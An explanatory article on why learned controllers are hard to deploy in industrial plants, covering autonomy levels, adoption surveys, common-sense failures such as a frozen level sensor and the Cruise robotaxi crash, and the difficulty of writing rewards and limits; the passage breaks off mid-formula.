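# Barriers to deploying learning-based autonomous systems in industry, and the automation paradox

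## What are learning-based autonomous systems, and where does industry use them?

Industrial automation means running a production process with instruments, computers and machinery in place of manual work. Refineries use it to hold temperatures and flows steady, and bottling lines use it to keep conveyors in step. Most of this automation follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. A learning-based autonomous system completes a task without human intervention and relies on a learned controller or learned perception to do so. A learned controller chooses actions using a rule derived from data or simulated experience rather than written by an engineer. Learned perception interprets sensor data using rules acquired in the same way, as when a neural network detects a leaking pipe in a camera image.

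Learning-based autonomous systems are still uncommon in live operation, partly because of three technical obstacles. First, they lack common-sense knowledge, the everyday understanding of objects, people and causes that human operators have without being taught. Second, their designers struggle to express everything the plant should achieve as a formula. Third, the simulator used to train a controller never exactly matches the real site. Each obstacle means that people must still handle some situations. The automation paradox is that as the automation improves, these people get less practice and have less reason to pay attention, so they may be poorly prepared to step in when it matters.

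### Automated, autonomous and learned

Engineers use the word "autonomous" loosely. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones by their flexibility. An automated system executes a fixed sequence of actions that engineers designed, while an autonomous system chooses its own actions based on its goals. *The Autonomous Industrial Plant* (Isaksson, 2019), a conference lecture from the equipment maker ABB, uses the word only for systems that can change their behaviour without manual intervention when something unanticipated happens.

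*Unmanned and Autonomous Systems* (Borghesan, Zagorowska and Mercangöz, 2022), an analysis of the process and energy industries, defines autonomy more broadly, as the ability of an automation system to complete a task without human intervention. The task can be small. A feedback loop on a valve qualifies, and so does a program that reads stock levels in one database and writes orders into another. A thermostat would be autonomous under this definition but not under Isaksson's. The broader definition has the practical advantage of applying to each task separately, so it can describe a plant that has hundreds of autonomous tasks but still needs a crew around the clock.

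How autonomous a system is doesn't depend on whether it learned its behaviour. At Aasta Hansteen, a gas field in the Norwegian Sea, ABB installed a "one button start-up" that saves operators about 5,000 clicks and up to ten hours. In *Autonomous systems – five years on*, a vendor's account, Isaksson and Gamer explain that the key was to automate what supplier and customer had learned over many years of running platforms. The system has a good deal of autonomy, but its knowledge came from people. Systems that learn but have little autonomy are just as common. For example, a model may learn from vibration data to recognise a failing bearing, but only send a message to a technician.

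### The layers of plant control

Engineers control a plant in layers. The bottom layer, closest to the process, consists of local loops. Each loop measures a quantity such as a tank level, compares it with a target value (the setpoint) and adjusts a valve or motor to reduce the difference (the error). The usual algorithm is the PID controller, which computes its correction from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

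The next layer, supervisory control, coordinates many loops and adjusts their setpoints, often by model predictive control (MPC). In MPC, an explicit model of the plant forecasts the effect of possible moves over the coming minutes or hours, and an optimiser picks the best sequence. The controller applies only the first move, then repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. Above supervisory control, planners and their software schedule which products to make and when, and business systems handle orders and stock.

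The safety system sits outside this stack. *From control loop to learning system*, a 2026 trend report from the process-industry trade fair ACHEMA, stresses that functional safety under the standard IEC 61511 remains a separate layer even in an autonomous plant. The optimiser may work within set operating limits, and independent equipment must prevent dangerous conditions whatever the optimiser does. If operators lose control of the process, the safety system shuts it down automatically.

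Learned controllers can work at several of these layers. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes research that uses reinforcement learning to tune or augment PID loops without replacing them. At higher layers, researchers have used it to choose economically good setpoints. In one such design, an MPC layer underneath keeps the plant within its constraints.

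According to Borghesan and colleagues, operators in highly automated plants still coordinate the automatic functions, answer alarms, and walk the site to take samples and look for faults that instruments don't detect. MPC relieves them of some mental work, but they then have to supervise it. Their most critical task is handling abnormal situations, such as a unit trip or a brief power failure, which fall outside the normal operation for which engineers designed the automation. Today's automation cannot handle most of these events alone, so an operator has to choose a course of action, usually in limited time and with incomplete information about the plant. The choice is often an on-or-off one, such as stopping a machine, diverting a flow or deactivating a control function, whereas routine control involves small continuous corrections.

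Borghesan and colleagues accept that human error causes most of these upsets. They add that this is unsurprising when people are responsible for most of the oversight, and that operator errors mostly stem from faults in the organisation or the design.

### How a controller learns: a factory heating network

Many learned controllers are trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which uses trial and error to maximise a numerical reward summed over time. For example, a factory might have a gas boiler and an electric heat pump that send hot water through a network of pipes to the production halls. A storage tank can hold several hours' worth of heat. Every 15 minutes, a controller sets the output of the boiler and the heat pump.

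The state is the information that describes the network at a given moment, here the tank, hall and outdoor temperatures, the price of electricity and the upcoming shifts. The action is the pair of settings for the boiler and heat pump. After each action, the network moves to a new state that depends partly on chance, since someone may leave a loading door open or the weather may change. Bloor and colleagues write this as the probability of the next state given the present state and action.

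The reward is a score for each step, and the formula that produces it is the reward function. A simple one for the factory would be

reward = −(energy cost in euros) − 20 × (degrees by which the coldest hall falls below 18 °C).

If a step costs €12 and the coldest hall is at 16.5 °C, which is 1.5 °C below the 18 °C minimum, the reward is −12 − (20 × 1.5) = −42. Someone has to choose the 20, the penalty in euros for each degree below the minimum, and a different choice would produce a different controller.

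A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action. A hand-written policy might include "if electricity is cheap and the tank is below 60 °C, run the heat pump at full power". A learned policy is typically a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs the settings. During training, the algorithm tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the policy to favour those that were followed by higher total rewards.

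To add up rewards over time, RL commonly uses a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The objective function, the quantity that training maximises, is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The choice of γ matters more than it might seem to. Six hours are 24 steps. With γ = 0.99, a euro saved six hours from now counts for 0.99²⁴, or about 79 cents. With γ = 0.90 it counts for about 8 cents, and the policy would have little reason to fill the tank at night for the morning shift. Bloor and colleagues state the problem with costs in place of rewards and over a fixed number of steps. Flipping the sign turns one into the other.

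They also express hard limits as separate constraints, such as keeping the water below a maximum temperature with at least a chosen probability. The usual form of constrained RL satisfies such limits only on average, which they consider typically insufficient for engineering systems.

MPC could run the same heating network, but it would need equations for the pipes, the tank and the halls, and it would have to solve an optimisation problem every 15 minutes. RL does most of its computing beforehand and then only evaluates the policy, and it can learn from samples of behaviour where nobody has a complete set of equations. This makes RL attractive where the process is strongly nonlinear or the choices are on-or-off, because both make the repeated optimisation in MPC computationally demanding. However, Bloor and colleagues point out that standard RL does not inherently guarantee stability or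 settling exactly on a setpoint, and plant engineers care about both.

### Six levels of autonomy

Plants rarely go from manual to autonomous operation in one step, so the industry describes levels of autonomy. *The autonomous industrial plant* (Gamer, Hoernicke and colleagues, 2020) proposed six levels for the process industry, inspired by the car industry's standard for self-driving. The table condenses the wording that Isaksson, a co-author, presented in 2019.

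| Level | Division of work in the plant | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People carry out all operations without assistance | Manual control of all equipment |
| 1 | Automation gives decision support; people are always responsible | Loops hold the steady state; people start up, shut down and change over by hand |
| 2 | Automation takes control in certain situations when people request it | Automation assists with start-up, changeover and shutdown; people correct faults, with decision support |
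| 3 | Automation is in control in certain situations, raises issues and proposes solutions; people confirm | Automation corrects known deviations; people get decision support for unknown faults |
| 4 | Automation has full control in certain situations; people supervise | Automation corrects and avoids faults by itself in those situations |
| 5 | Full autonomy in all situations; people may be absent | No supervision |

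A single plant can occupy several levels at once. Gamer and colleagues argue that control-room operation, field work, production planning and the engineering done before the plant runs may each need their own level. Isaksson explains that the car is a poor template for plants because a driver controls only a few quantities, such as speed and lane position, while a plant has dozens to hundreds of setpoints. A driver can also drive almost any car, but operators cannot easily move from one plant to another.

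Nothing in the scale refers to learning, and a plant could in principle reach Level 4 on hand-written logic alone. The hard step is from known deviations, for which engineers can write responses in advance, to unforeseen faults. Borghesan and colleagues consider expert systems with a fixed logical structure too rigid for the variety of possible upsets, and suggest combining machine learning with symbolic AI (software that reasons with explicit rules and facts).

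### Why some plants are easier than others

Borghesan and colleagues argue that the level of autonomy a plant can reach depends on its complexity. The cost of building an autonomous solution rises with the complexity of the task, and they expect it to rise exponentially. A plant's size contributes less to its complexity than one might guess. Complexity in their sense comes from tight coupling and variation: streams that recycle material from late stages to early ones, units that share one steam supply, small buffer tanks, few spare machines, solids in the flow, frequent changes of product, and raw material of uncertain quality.

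They illustrate this with a plot of automation capability against plant complexity. A boundary curve shows what current technology can achieve at each level of complexity. Operators and engineers have to fill any gap between a plant's automation and its required performance with mental work.

Their two extreme cases are an air separation unit, which splits air into gases such as oxygen and nitrogen, and a pulp and paper mill. The air separation unit could run unattended with present technology, because its raw material hardly varies and it makes only a few products. The mill could not, because its wood varies and it has to move fibre slurries through recycle loops and switch between paper grades.

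The plot is conceptual. Borghesan and colleagues do not measure complexity or fit the exponential curve to data, so their argument is more useful for ranking plants than for predicting when one will cross the boundary. It also implies that owners can increase autonomy by simplifying the plant, for example with a buffer tank or a redundant pump, as well as by improving the technology. Simplifying costs money, because most sources of complexity are there to save energy or add flexibility. Better automation may not reduce the operators' burden if the owner uses it to run an even more complicated plant.

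At least one recent case seems not to fit the ranking. According to ACHEMA, a production line in Covestro's existing polyester plant at Dormagen, Germany, has operated autonomously since June 2024, with AI managing the work from order acceptance to logistics. It is a batch process with changing products and recipes, so it should rank towards the difficult end. Perhaps the boundary of what can run autonomously has moved since 2022. But the case covers only one line rather than a whole site, and it may equally show that a well-chosen part of a complex site is simple enough to run autonomously.

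### How much is in use

Some industrial plants already use learned control in production. Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*, a 2026 trade-press article, reports that the chemical maker ENEOS Materials still runs a distillation column in Japan with an RL controller that it first tested in 2022. At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several AI agents adjust temperature, solvent concentration and circulation rates in the step that strips hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. ACHEMA reports that this project, run by the oil company Aramco and the automation supplier Yokogawa, cut solvent and steam use by 15% and electricity use by 5%. These accounts come from operators and suppliers with an interest in success, so they are good evidence that the systems run but weaker evidence of how much they save.

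Mining has gone further with autonomy, whether or not the systems use learning. The equipment maker Epiroc reported in early 2023 that 96 haul trucks at Roy Hill, a mine in Western Australia, were to run without drivers. Isaksson and Gamer think some industrial sites may reach Levels 4 and 5 before road vehicles do, because a mine is a fenced area where everyone has safety training.

Figures for the whole industry are much less reliable. Schneider Electric's *Global Study Shows Energy Industry Ramping Up Investment in Autonomous Operations* (2026) announced a survey of 400 senior energy and chemicals executives in 12 countries, who reported that their organisations operate at "70% autonomy" and plan to reach 80% by 2030. Schneider Electric sells the automation in question, and the executives rated their own companies. Chemical Processing reports that the underlying average was 3.52 out of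 5 on a maturity scale from the consultancy ARC Advisory Group. Dividing 3.52 by 5 gives 70%, so the figure is a maturity score and does not mean that 70% of the work happens without people.

Independent evidence suggests a lower level of autonomy. NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industry, polled participants at its November 2025 conference, and ACHEMA reports that most placed themselves at Level 2. POWTECH TECHNOPHARM (2026), the website of another trade fair, cites the same poll and describes the chemical industry as "still in its infancy" on autonomy. Neither source gives percentages for the poll.

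The gap between the two surveys may come partly from their scales. A plant with ordinary PID loops already reaches Level 2 on ARC's scale, whereas Gamer and colleagues' taxonomy places automatic loops at Level 1. The respondents also differ, and automation specialists at a user meeting see manual workarounds that an executive may not. I would put more weight on the specialists' answers, but neither survey counts learned controllers, and a plant could score well on either scale without having one.

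Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, systematically reviewed agents built around foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. They screened 2,341 records, kept 88 publications that described a concrete application, and graded each on the nine-step technology readiness scale, which runs from basic principles to operational use. Three quarters (66 publications) fell in the middle band of laboratory validation and demonstration, and only 8, or 9.1%, reached the deployment band. User assistance made up 30.9% of the purposes that the publications reported, compared with 10.0% for control.

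Henkel and colleagues also counted 308 mentions of limitations. The most common, with 44 mentions, was limited generalisation and real-world validity, which covers systems that had worked only in simulation, on narrow benchmarks or at a single site. Hallucination and unstable output had 33 mentions, as did poor or scarce data, and computing cost and delay had 29. The reviewers caution that a frequently mentioned limitation is not necessarily a severe one. The true share of deployed systems could be higher than 9.1%, because the search ended in September 2025 and misses the latest models, and because companies with working systems have little reason to publish.

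Before these models arrived, Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues surveyed developers of autonomous systems about their methods. Between April and June 2019, 38 respondents described 58 autonomous components. Machine learning was used in 12% of the components (about seven), and rule-based methods in 35%. These figures are dated, and they only loosely represent factories and process plants because respondents came mainly from space, aviation and the military.

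### What is left for people

Below Level 5, a person must handle whatever the system cannot. Missing common-sense knowledge, a badly chosen reward or an inaccurate simulator therefore limits what a learned controller can do and also determines which situations are left to the operator. These tend to be the unusual ones. Borghesan and colleagues write that as autonomy spreads, fewer operators look after more units, have less to do with each of them, and react only to the most critical upsets because the automation handles the rest. They suspect that, beyond some point, this could prevent a plant from adding autonomy step by step. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the underlying argument in 1983, about automation that engineers had written by hand.

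## What goes wrong when a system lacks common-sense knowledge?

In *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, written at the US defence research agency DARPA, Gunning (2018) divides common-sense knowledge into intuitive physics, intuitive psychology, and the ordinary facts an average adult knows. Gunning's example is the sentence "I saw the Grand Canyon flying to New York". Any adult understands at once that the canyon was not flying. In a plant, common sense includes knowing that liquid does not vanish, that instruments break, and that someone who left a toolbox beside a pump is probably coming back.

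Having common-sense knowledge is only part of having common sense. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) argues that when we ask people to use common sense, we expect them to apply background knowledge to a decision or a surprising experience. A machine could answer any number of obvious questions correctly and still fail to apply its knowledge in these situations.

### A frozen level sensor

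Suppose a buffer tank in a chemical plant has a floor area of 10 m² and is 4 m high. Liquid flows in at 30 m³ per hour. A learned controller adjusts the speed of the outlet pump to keep the level at 2 m. It slows the pump when the level is low and speeds it up when the level is high.

One night the level dips to 1.8 m and the sensor freezes at that value. The tank passes through 1.8 m several times a day, so no alarm sounds. The policy does what it did in training and cuts the outflow to 24 m³ per hour so that the tank can refill. If the sensor were working, the reading would climb and the pump would soon return to its normal speed. But the reading stays at 1.8 m, so the pump stays slow. The real level rises by

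(inflow − outflow) ÷ area = (30 − 24) ÷ 10 = 0.6 m per hour.

The tank has 2.2 m of free height left, so it will overflow in about 3 hours and 40 minutes.

An experienced operator looking at the same numbers would notice that the level should have risen 10 cm in the ten minutes since the pump slowed down, yet the trend on the screen is flat. A faulty level sensor could explain this, but so could a leak or a bad flow meter. However, real level readings jitter a little as the liquid moves, and this line is perfectly straight, which suggests the sensor is at fault. The operator would ask a colleague to check the sight glass on the tank, then switch the pump to manual and speed it up.

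The arithmetic is simple, and the policy may even have had both flows among its inputs. But the level reading was correct throughout training, so a policy that followed it always earned a good reward, and nothing encouraged the network to compare the reading with the flows.

In a well-designed plant, an independent high-level switch would stop the feed before the tank overflowed. The company would then lose production rather than spill chemicals, and the operators would have to deal with an unplanned shutdown.

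### Why engineers can't simply write it down

An engineer could handle this case by adding a rule that ignores the sensor when the flows imply a changing level but the reading doesn't change. Plants commonly use such plausibility checks. But the rule has exceptions, some of which have exceptions of their own. A flow meter may be wrong, or someone may have opened an unmetered drain line, in which case the level reading could be correct.

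John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, ran into this difficulty when he tried to express common sense in formal logic, and he called it the qualification problem. His example was crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat must not leak, and it needs unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. Someone can always think of another condition, and a long list makes the rule almost impossible to use because the system has to check every item.

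People assume the boat will work unless something suggests otherwise, so they don't check such a list. McCarthy proposed a form of reasoning, circumscription, that imitates this by assuming that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts. A system that uses it doesn't have to rule out every conceivable problem in advance, but someone still has to supply the facts that connect a clue to a problem, such as the fact that a perfectly flat trend often means a dead sensor.

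Experts can't always supply those facts. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell", and called such knowledge tacit. We recognise a friend's face, for example, without being able to describe how. An operator may say that a trend "looked dead" but be unable to give a threshold that a programmer could use. Much common sense also goes unrecorded for a more mundane reason. According to Gunning, people see no need to state the obvious.

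### Why training data doesn't supply it

A machine learning system can learn from examples without anyone putting the knowledge into words, but common sense matters most in situations that the examples hardly cover. If the level sensor freezes for two hours once every three years, a log with one entry per minute contains 120 faulty entries among about 1.6 million, or one in 13,000. A policy could mishandle all of them and its average score would barely change.

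Combinations of faults are rarer still. A unit with 50 instruments has 1,225 possible pairs of failed instruments, and most will never fail together during the plant's life. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, write that the number of such combinations grows exponentially and that new kinds of objects and events keep appearing after the developers have finished their work.

A learned system also relies on correlations, which can break. The sensor reading and the true liquid level moved together in every training example, so the policy did not learn to distinguish them. An operator knows that the liquid level causes the reading and that a fault can stop the reading from following the level.

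In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) doubts that engineers can keep relying indefinitely on the usual remedy of collecting more data. Her example is a road sign partly hidden by a branch. A driver recognises the sign easily, but a vision system of that time could miss it. Engineers can gather more pictures of partly hidden signs, but each new sensor and each new set of conditions may need its own large collection.

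Simulation weakens this objection, because engineers can freeze a simulated sensor as often as they like. A policy trained this way, with access to the flows and recent readings, could well learn to handle the tank. But engineers can only simulate the faults they have thought of, so the list of training scenarios is just as hard to complete as the list of exceptions.

### The Cruise robotaxi collision

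The best-documented case of a machine missing something a person would have understood is a road accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A pedestrian crossed against a red signal and stopped in the path of a Nissan with a human driver. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car also hit her, stopped briefly, and then drove on with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

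Cruise (2024) published the results of an investigation it had commissioned, including a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The analysis relies on data from Cruise, but it is detailed enough to reconstruct the sequence of events.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's first contact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane; this is the last moment at which braking could prevent contact |
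| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at about 30 km/h |
| +1.78 | The robotaxi comes to a stop |
| +1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| +3.8 | The traction control reacts because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| +5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest after dragging her about 6 m |

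Whether this was a failure of knowledge or of perception depends on the part of the sequence. Before the first collision, perception worked well. The robotaxi had detected the pedestrian more than half a minute earlier and classified her correctly, and its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The gap in knowledge was in the planning software, which considered only whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's path. It did not consider that they might hit each other, or that a person struck by a car can land in the next lane.

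It is less clear whether filling the gap would have prevented the impact. Exponent concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the robotaxi had several ways to avoid it. By Exponent's figures, about 2.1 seconds passed between the Nissan's impact and the last useful moment to brake. That is little time for a driver surprised at night, whose reaction time Exponent assumes to be two to three seconds, but plenty for a computer. The paper therefore seems to have the better argument on this point.

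Perception did fail at the moment of contact, because the pedestrian was lying so close to the car that its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg. The software therefore misjudged her position and registered a side impact instead of a frontal one. It was set to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept the software from accepting the spot as a place to stop. Exponent identifies the misclassified impact as the root cause of the dragging and the map error as a contributing factor.

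A human driver could have made the same mistake about where the car had hit her and still not have dragged her. The driver could have inferred that she might be underneath, because she had been in front of the car, there had been an impact, and she was no longer in view. Exponent writes that an alert driver would have known that some kind of impact had occurred and would have investigated before driving on. The robotaxi's software made no such inference, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The car finally stopped because the wheel speeds suggested a malfunction. Faulty perception led to the dragging, but common sense would have made the error much less harmful.

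The case is weaker evidence about learned controllers in particular. Cruise's prediction software was a deep-learning model, but the car's response to a collision seems to have followed a scheme that engineers designed, with a prescribed manoeuvre for each level of severity. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) notes that the critical flaw lay in a manoeuvre meant to improve safety, since pulling over takes a car out of traffic. The rule was sensible, but it needed an exception for cases where the car has hit a pedestrian, telling it to wait until a remote operator confirms that it is safe to move. That exception is easy to write with hindsight. Cruise reported that it updated the software and filed a recall in November 2023. Such an update can fix the known case, but other exceptions may still be missing.

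### Is learning to blame?

Cummings argues that the problem lies in machine learning itself. She distinguishes bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from sensor data, from top-down reasoning, which uses expectations to fill in what the sensors miss. For example, a driver who sees fragments of a lane marking on a snowy road uses top-down reasoning to infer where the rest must be. In her view, learned systems only reason bottom-up. They find patterns but cannot reason about causes, so they cannot work out what to do in a new situation.

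She links this to four kinds of behaviour that require increasingly more top-down reasoning: skills, rules, knowledge and expertise. Keeping a car in its lane is a skill, and stopping at a stop sign follows a rule. Recognising a half-hidden stop sign takes knowledge, and dealing with several contradictory signs takes expertise. Learned systems do well at skills as long as the sensors are reliable. In the tank example, holding the level is a skill, while realising that the reading is false takes knowledge.

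One of her cases is a driverless shuttle that was involved in a crash with a lorry. The lorry was reversing slowly, and its driver expected the shuttle to back up too, as a human driver would have done. The shuttle had no rule for this. It also could not drive in reverse, which makes the case less convincing, because even if common sense had let the shuttle understand the lorry driver's intention, it could not have backed away.

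In *Autonomous Systems – An Architectural Characterization*, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis (2018) divides autonomy into five functions: perceiving the surroundings, maintaining a model of them, choosing goals, planning, and adapting all of this over time. The first two together amount to understanding the situation. He argues that people do this largely through common-sense reasoning, which engineers have no practical way of extracting from them. He considers machine learning essential, but says it meets only a small part of what an autonomous system needs.

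Harel and colleagues go further, claiming that many of the challenges would remain even if researchers solved every open problem in machine learning, or if engineers used only hand-written programs. One of their examples is a delivery vehicle on a factory floor. A worker might drop a contact lens that the vehicle cannot see, and need to stop the vehicle at once. Or emergency work might block the vehicle's normal route, and someone would have to tell it to use the ramp behind another building. These situations are difficult whichever technique the developers used, because a factory is full of people doing unplanned things.

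The Cruise collision fits this view better than Cummings's, because the exception was apparently missing from logic that people had designed. But her argument explains why a learned controller can be at a disadvantage to a hand-written one. An engineer writing a level controller can add the tank's mass balance in a few lines, whereas a policy will learn it only if the training rewards that.

### What foundation models change

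When Cummings and Sifakis made these arguments, designers had no convenient source of general knowledge to build into a machine. Foundation models now provide one. Today's language models can explain why the level in a tank should rise when more liquid enters than leaves, and many can also interpret pictures. They acquired this knowledge from enormous amounts of text and images, without anyone interviewing experts or listing exceptions. Cummings's claim that machine learning fundamentally lacks top-down reasoning is therefore too strong for current systems.

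Some researchers still see a fundamental limit. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that the hardest form of adaptation is for a system to recognise gaps in its own knowledge and act to fill them, and that deriving new knowledge from old requires a formal representation, which current machine learning does not support. Its examples are inferring that a road is probably slippery if it is raining, and that a driver who is signalling will probably turn. Language models draw both conclusions easily, but they can't guarantee that all their conclusions are consistent with one another, as a formal system can. The disagreement is now more about whether their reasoning is dependable than about whether they reason at all.

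Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, describes a three-layer design for connecting a language model to a plant. The bottom layer is the physical equipment. The middle layer is a digital twin, a software representation that stays synchronised with the equipment and offers functions for operating it. In the top layer, the language model receives a description of the current state, a task and instructions, all as text. It responds in a fixed format, and other software translates the response into a command.

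In case studies with prototypes, Xia found that most planned tasks could be executed and that the commands were largely correct. He also reports, however, that the design depends on precise digital representations, that the models need a lot of computing power, and that people still have to intervene in safety-critical conditions.

The first of these limitations matters for the frozen sensor. If the digital twin takes its level from that sensor, it will also show 1.8 m, and the language model will reason from the wrong level. The model could detect the contradiction if its input included the flows and the recent history, but something would have to prompt it to check. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* identifies the lack of such a trigger as a general weakness of AI systems, whereas people's common sense becomes active when something unexpected happens. In the tank, the fault is a reading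 that doesn't change, so a system that calls the model only when a value changes or an alarm sounds would never call it.

The review by Henkel and colleagues shows the same strengths and weaknesses across 88 publications, in which few systems had got beyond prototypes. Of these publications, 42% showed evidence of an agent dealing with uncertainty, such as incomplete or ambiguous information, compared with about 7% in an earlier review of conventional industrial agents. One would expect this difference if foundation models supply some of the missing common sense. Yet only 12.5% showed that the agent updated its internal model when the plant changed, compared with 22% in the earlier review. Henkel and colleagues counted a capability only where a publication described it, so the true shares may be higher. Still, the agents seem to have gained general knowledge faster than they have gained a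 reliable connection to the state of the equipment.

Unreliability is a further obstacle. The problems that Henkel and colleagues group under hallucination and instability include different answers to the same question on repeated runs, errors in arithmetic, and commands that the plant's software cannot execute. Another 22 reported limitations concerned sensitivity to the wording or order of the instructions. In continuous operation, a model that was right 99% of the time and checked the tank once a minute would be wrong about 14 times a day. The operators would probably start to ignore its warnings, and if it controlled the pump directly, they would have to watch it.

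The reviewers suspect that these agents rarely do production planning partly because their reliability is limited. Planning made up 6.5% of the purposes in their corpus, compared with 35.6% in the earlier review. The systems they covered use models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may well make fewer such errors. Fewer errors alone would not show that the newer models are reliable enough to run a plant unsupervised, because laboratory tests rarely last long enough to reveal a fault that occurs once every few years.

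Response time is a more manageable problem than it might seem. Henkel and colleagues found evidence of real-time capability in 31% of the publications, but they used the term for acting under tight time limits, and they say that guaranteed response times need more study. A language model that takes several seconds to answer is too slow to balance a fast pressure loop. It would be fast enough for the tank, because the operators have more than three hours. The robotaxi set off again within a tenth of a second of stopping, which left no time for deliberation, but it had no need to hurry. If it had stayed still by default, a slow model or a remote operator could have worked out where the pedestrian was.

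The evidence on robots is thinner. Henkel and colleagues' search terms included vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. But only three of the 88 publications fell under robotic manipulation and human-robot collaboration, too few to support conclusions about how such robots cope with surprises in a working factory.

Part of Sifakis's argument still holds for foundation models. They learn from what people have written or photographed, and much of what an operator knows about a particular plant exists in neither form. An operator may know, for example, that one valve sticks in cold weather or that one level sensor tends to freeze after cleaning. A company can record some of this in maintenance logs and give the model those logs, but Polanyi's point applies to whatever operators cannot put into words.

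A system that understood its surroundings perfectly would still need to know what to do about them. Harel and colleagues imagine their factory vehicle carrying an urgent and expensive delivery when a safety problem arises. With common sense, the vehicle can predict what is likely to happen if it continues or stops, but the company has to decide how much delay it will accept to reduce the risk.

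## Why is it hard to specify what the system should optimise?

A company can ask an experienced operator to keep the halls warm without wasting gas, and trust the operator to work out the details. With a learned controller, the company has to write the whole goal, including those details, as a formula before training starts. Training then searches for the behaviour that scores best under the formula, even if the company wanted something else.

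*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a real heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to make heat and electricity, a boiler adds heat, and a tank stores heat. The researchers judge a controller by its operating costs, security of supply (whether the heat arrives hot enough), energy efficiency, wear on the equipment and CO₂ emissions.

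Some of these goals conflict. To save money, the units should run when electricity is expensive and stop when it is cheap, with the tank supplying heat while they are off. But a nearly empty tank may leave production short of heat, and frequent starts wear out the units.

Gas and electricity have a price, but Lademann and colleagues point out that one can't directly express security of supply, efficiency or wear in money. Sometimes one can estimate the cost. For example, if a unit needs a €30,000 overhaul after every 2,000 starts, each start costs €15. Security of supply is harder to price, because water that is 3 °C too cold may do no harm during a lunch break but ruin a batch an hour later.

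Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest converting every outcome into money so that a designer can add them up. They found this easier than expected for some outcomes. The US Department of Transportation, for example, already prices small reductions in the risk of death, and in 2020 it used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life. So a goal sometimes lacks a price only because nobody has agreed on one yet. The plant's management should set that price, though in practice the task may fall to whoever trains the controller.

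Goals that nobody thought to state are the hardest to deal with, because a policy loses no reward by violating them. The reward in the earlier heating example included only the energy cost and the temperature of the coldest hall. A policy trained on it could switch the boiler on and off every 15 minutes without penalty. Operators know from common sense not to do this for long, so nobody thinks to forbid it.

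Even a goal everyone agrees on can be distorted when someone turns it into a number. Knox and colleagues tried to define a car's progress as the share of its route completed. Under this definition, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before setting off. The researchers would much prefer the second taxi for their own commutes.

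### Weights and limits

The usual way to combine several goals is a weighted sum:

reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each r scores one goal and each w sets how much that goal counts. Someone has to choose the goals, the way to measure them and all the weights. Adding the terms together without weights still sets a trade-off, because it gives every term a weight of 1. The trade-off then depends on the scale the designer happened to use for each term. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024), a survey of rewards for self-driving cars, found that most of the publications it covered did this.

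An invented example shows how much can hang on a weight. Suppose a heating network can run under either of two policies. Policy A costs €100 a day and leaves the supply 1 kelvin (K) too cold. Policy B costs €90 a day but leaves it 3 K too cold. (A difference of 1 K is the same as a difference of 1 °C.) If the designer charges w euros per kelvin per day, the totals to minimise are

A: 100 + w
B: 90 + 3w

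If w is the weight in euros per kelvin of temperature shortfall, option A totals 100 + w and option B totals 90 + 3w, so B has the lower total whenever w is below 5. B is 20 cents lower at €4.90 per kelvin and 20 cents higher at €5.10. The two totals barely differ, but the factory gets three times the temperature shortfall under B. An engineer who guessed the weight to the nearest euro would have little idea that the guess had determined which option was chosen.

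The alternative is to set a limit on one goal and optimise the other:

maximise the expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ d

The return is the sum of rewards over time, and "cost" means whatever the designer wants to limit, here the temperature shortfall. With a limit d of 2 K, policy A qualifies and B doesn't. Many managers would find "no more than 2 K" easier to discuss than a price per kelvin. They still have to decide which quantities to limit, how tight each limit should be and what period it covers.

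They also have to decide whether the limit applies on average or every day. If it applies only on average, the controller can do better than A by alternating daily between A and B. The average shortfall is then exactly 2 K and the average cost falls to €95, but the supply is 3 K too cold every second day. Training with an average limit can therefore produce a policy that satisfies the formula but breaks the limit the production manager had in mind. A limit that must hold at every moment usually has to be enforced separately while the controller runs.

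Many constrained RL algorithms convert the limit back into a weight. They maximise

expected return − λ × (expected cost − d)

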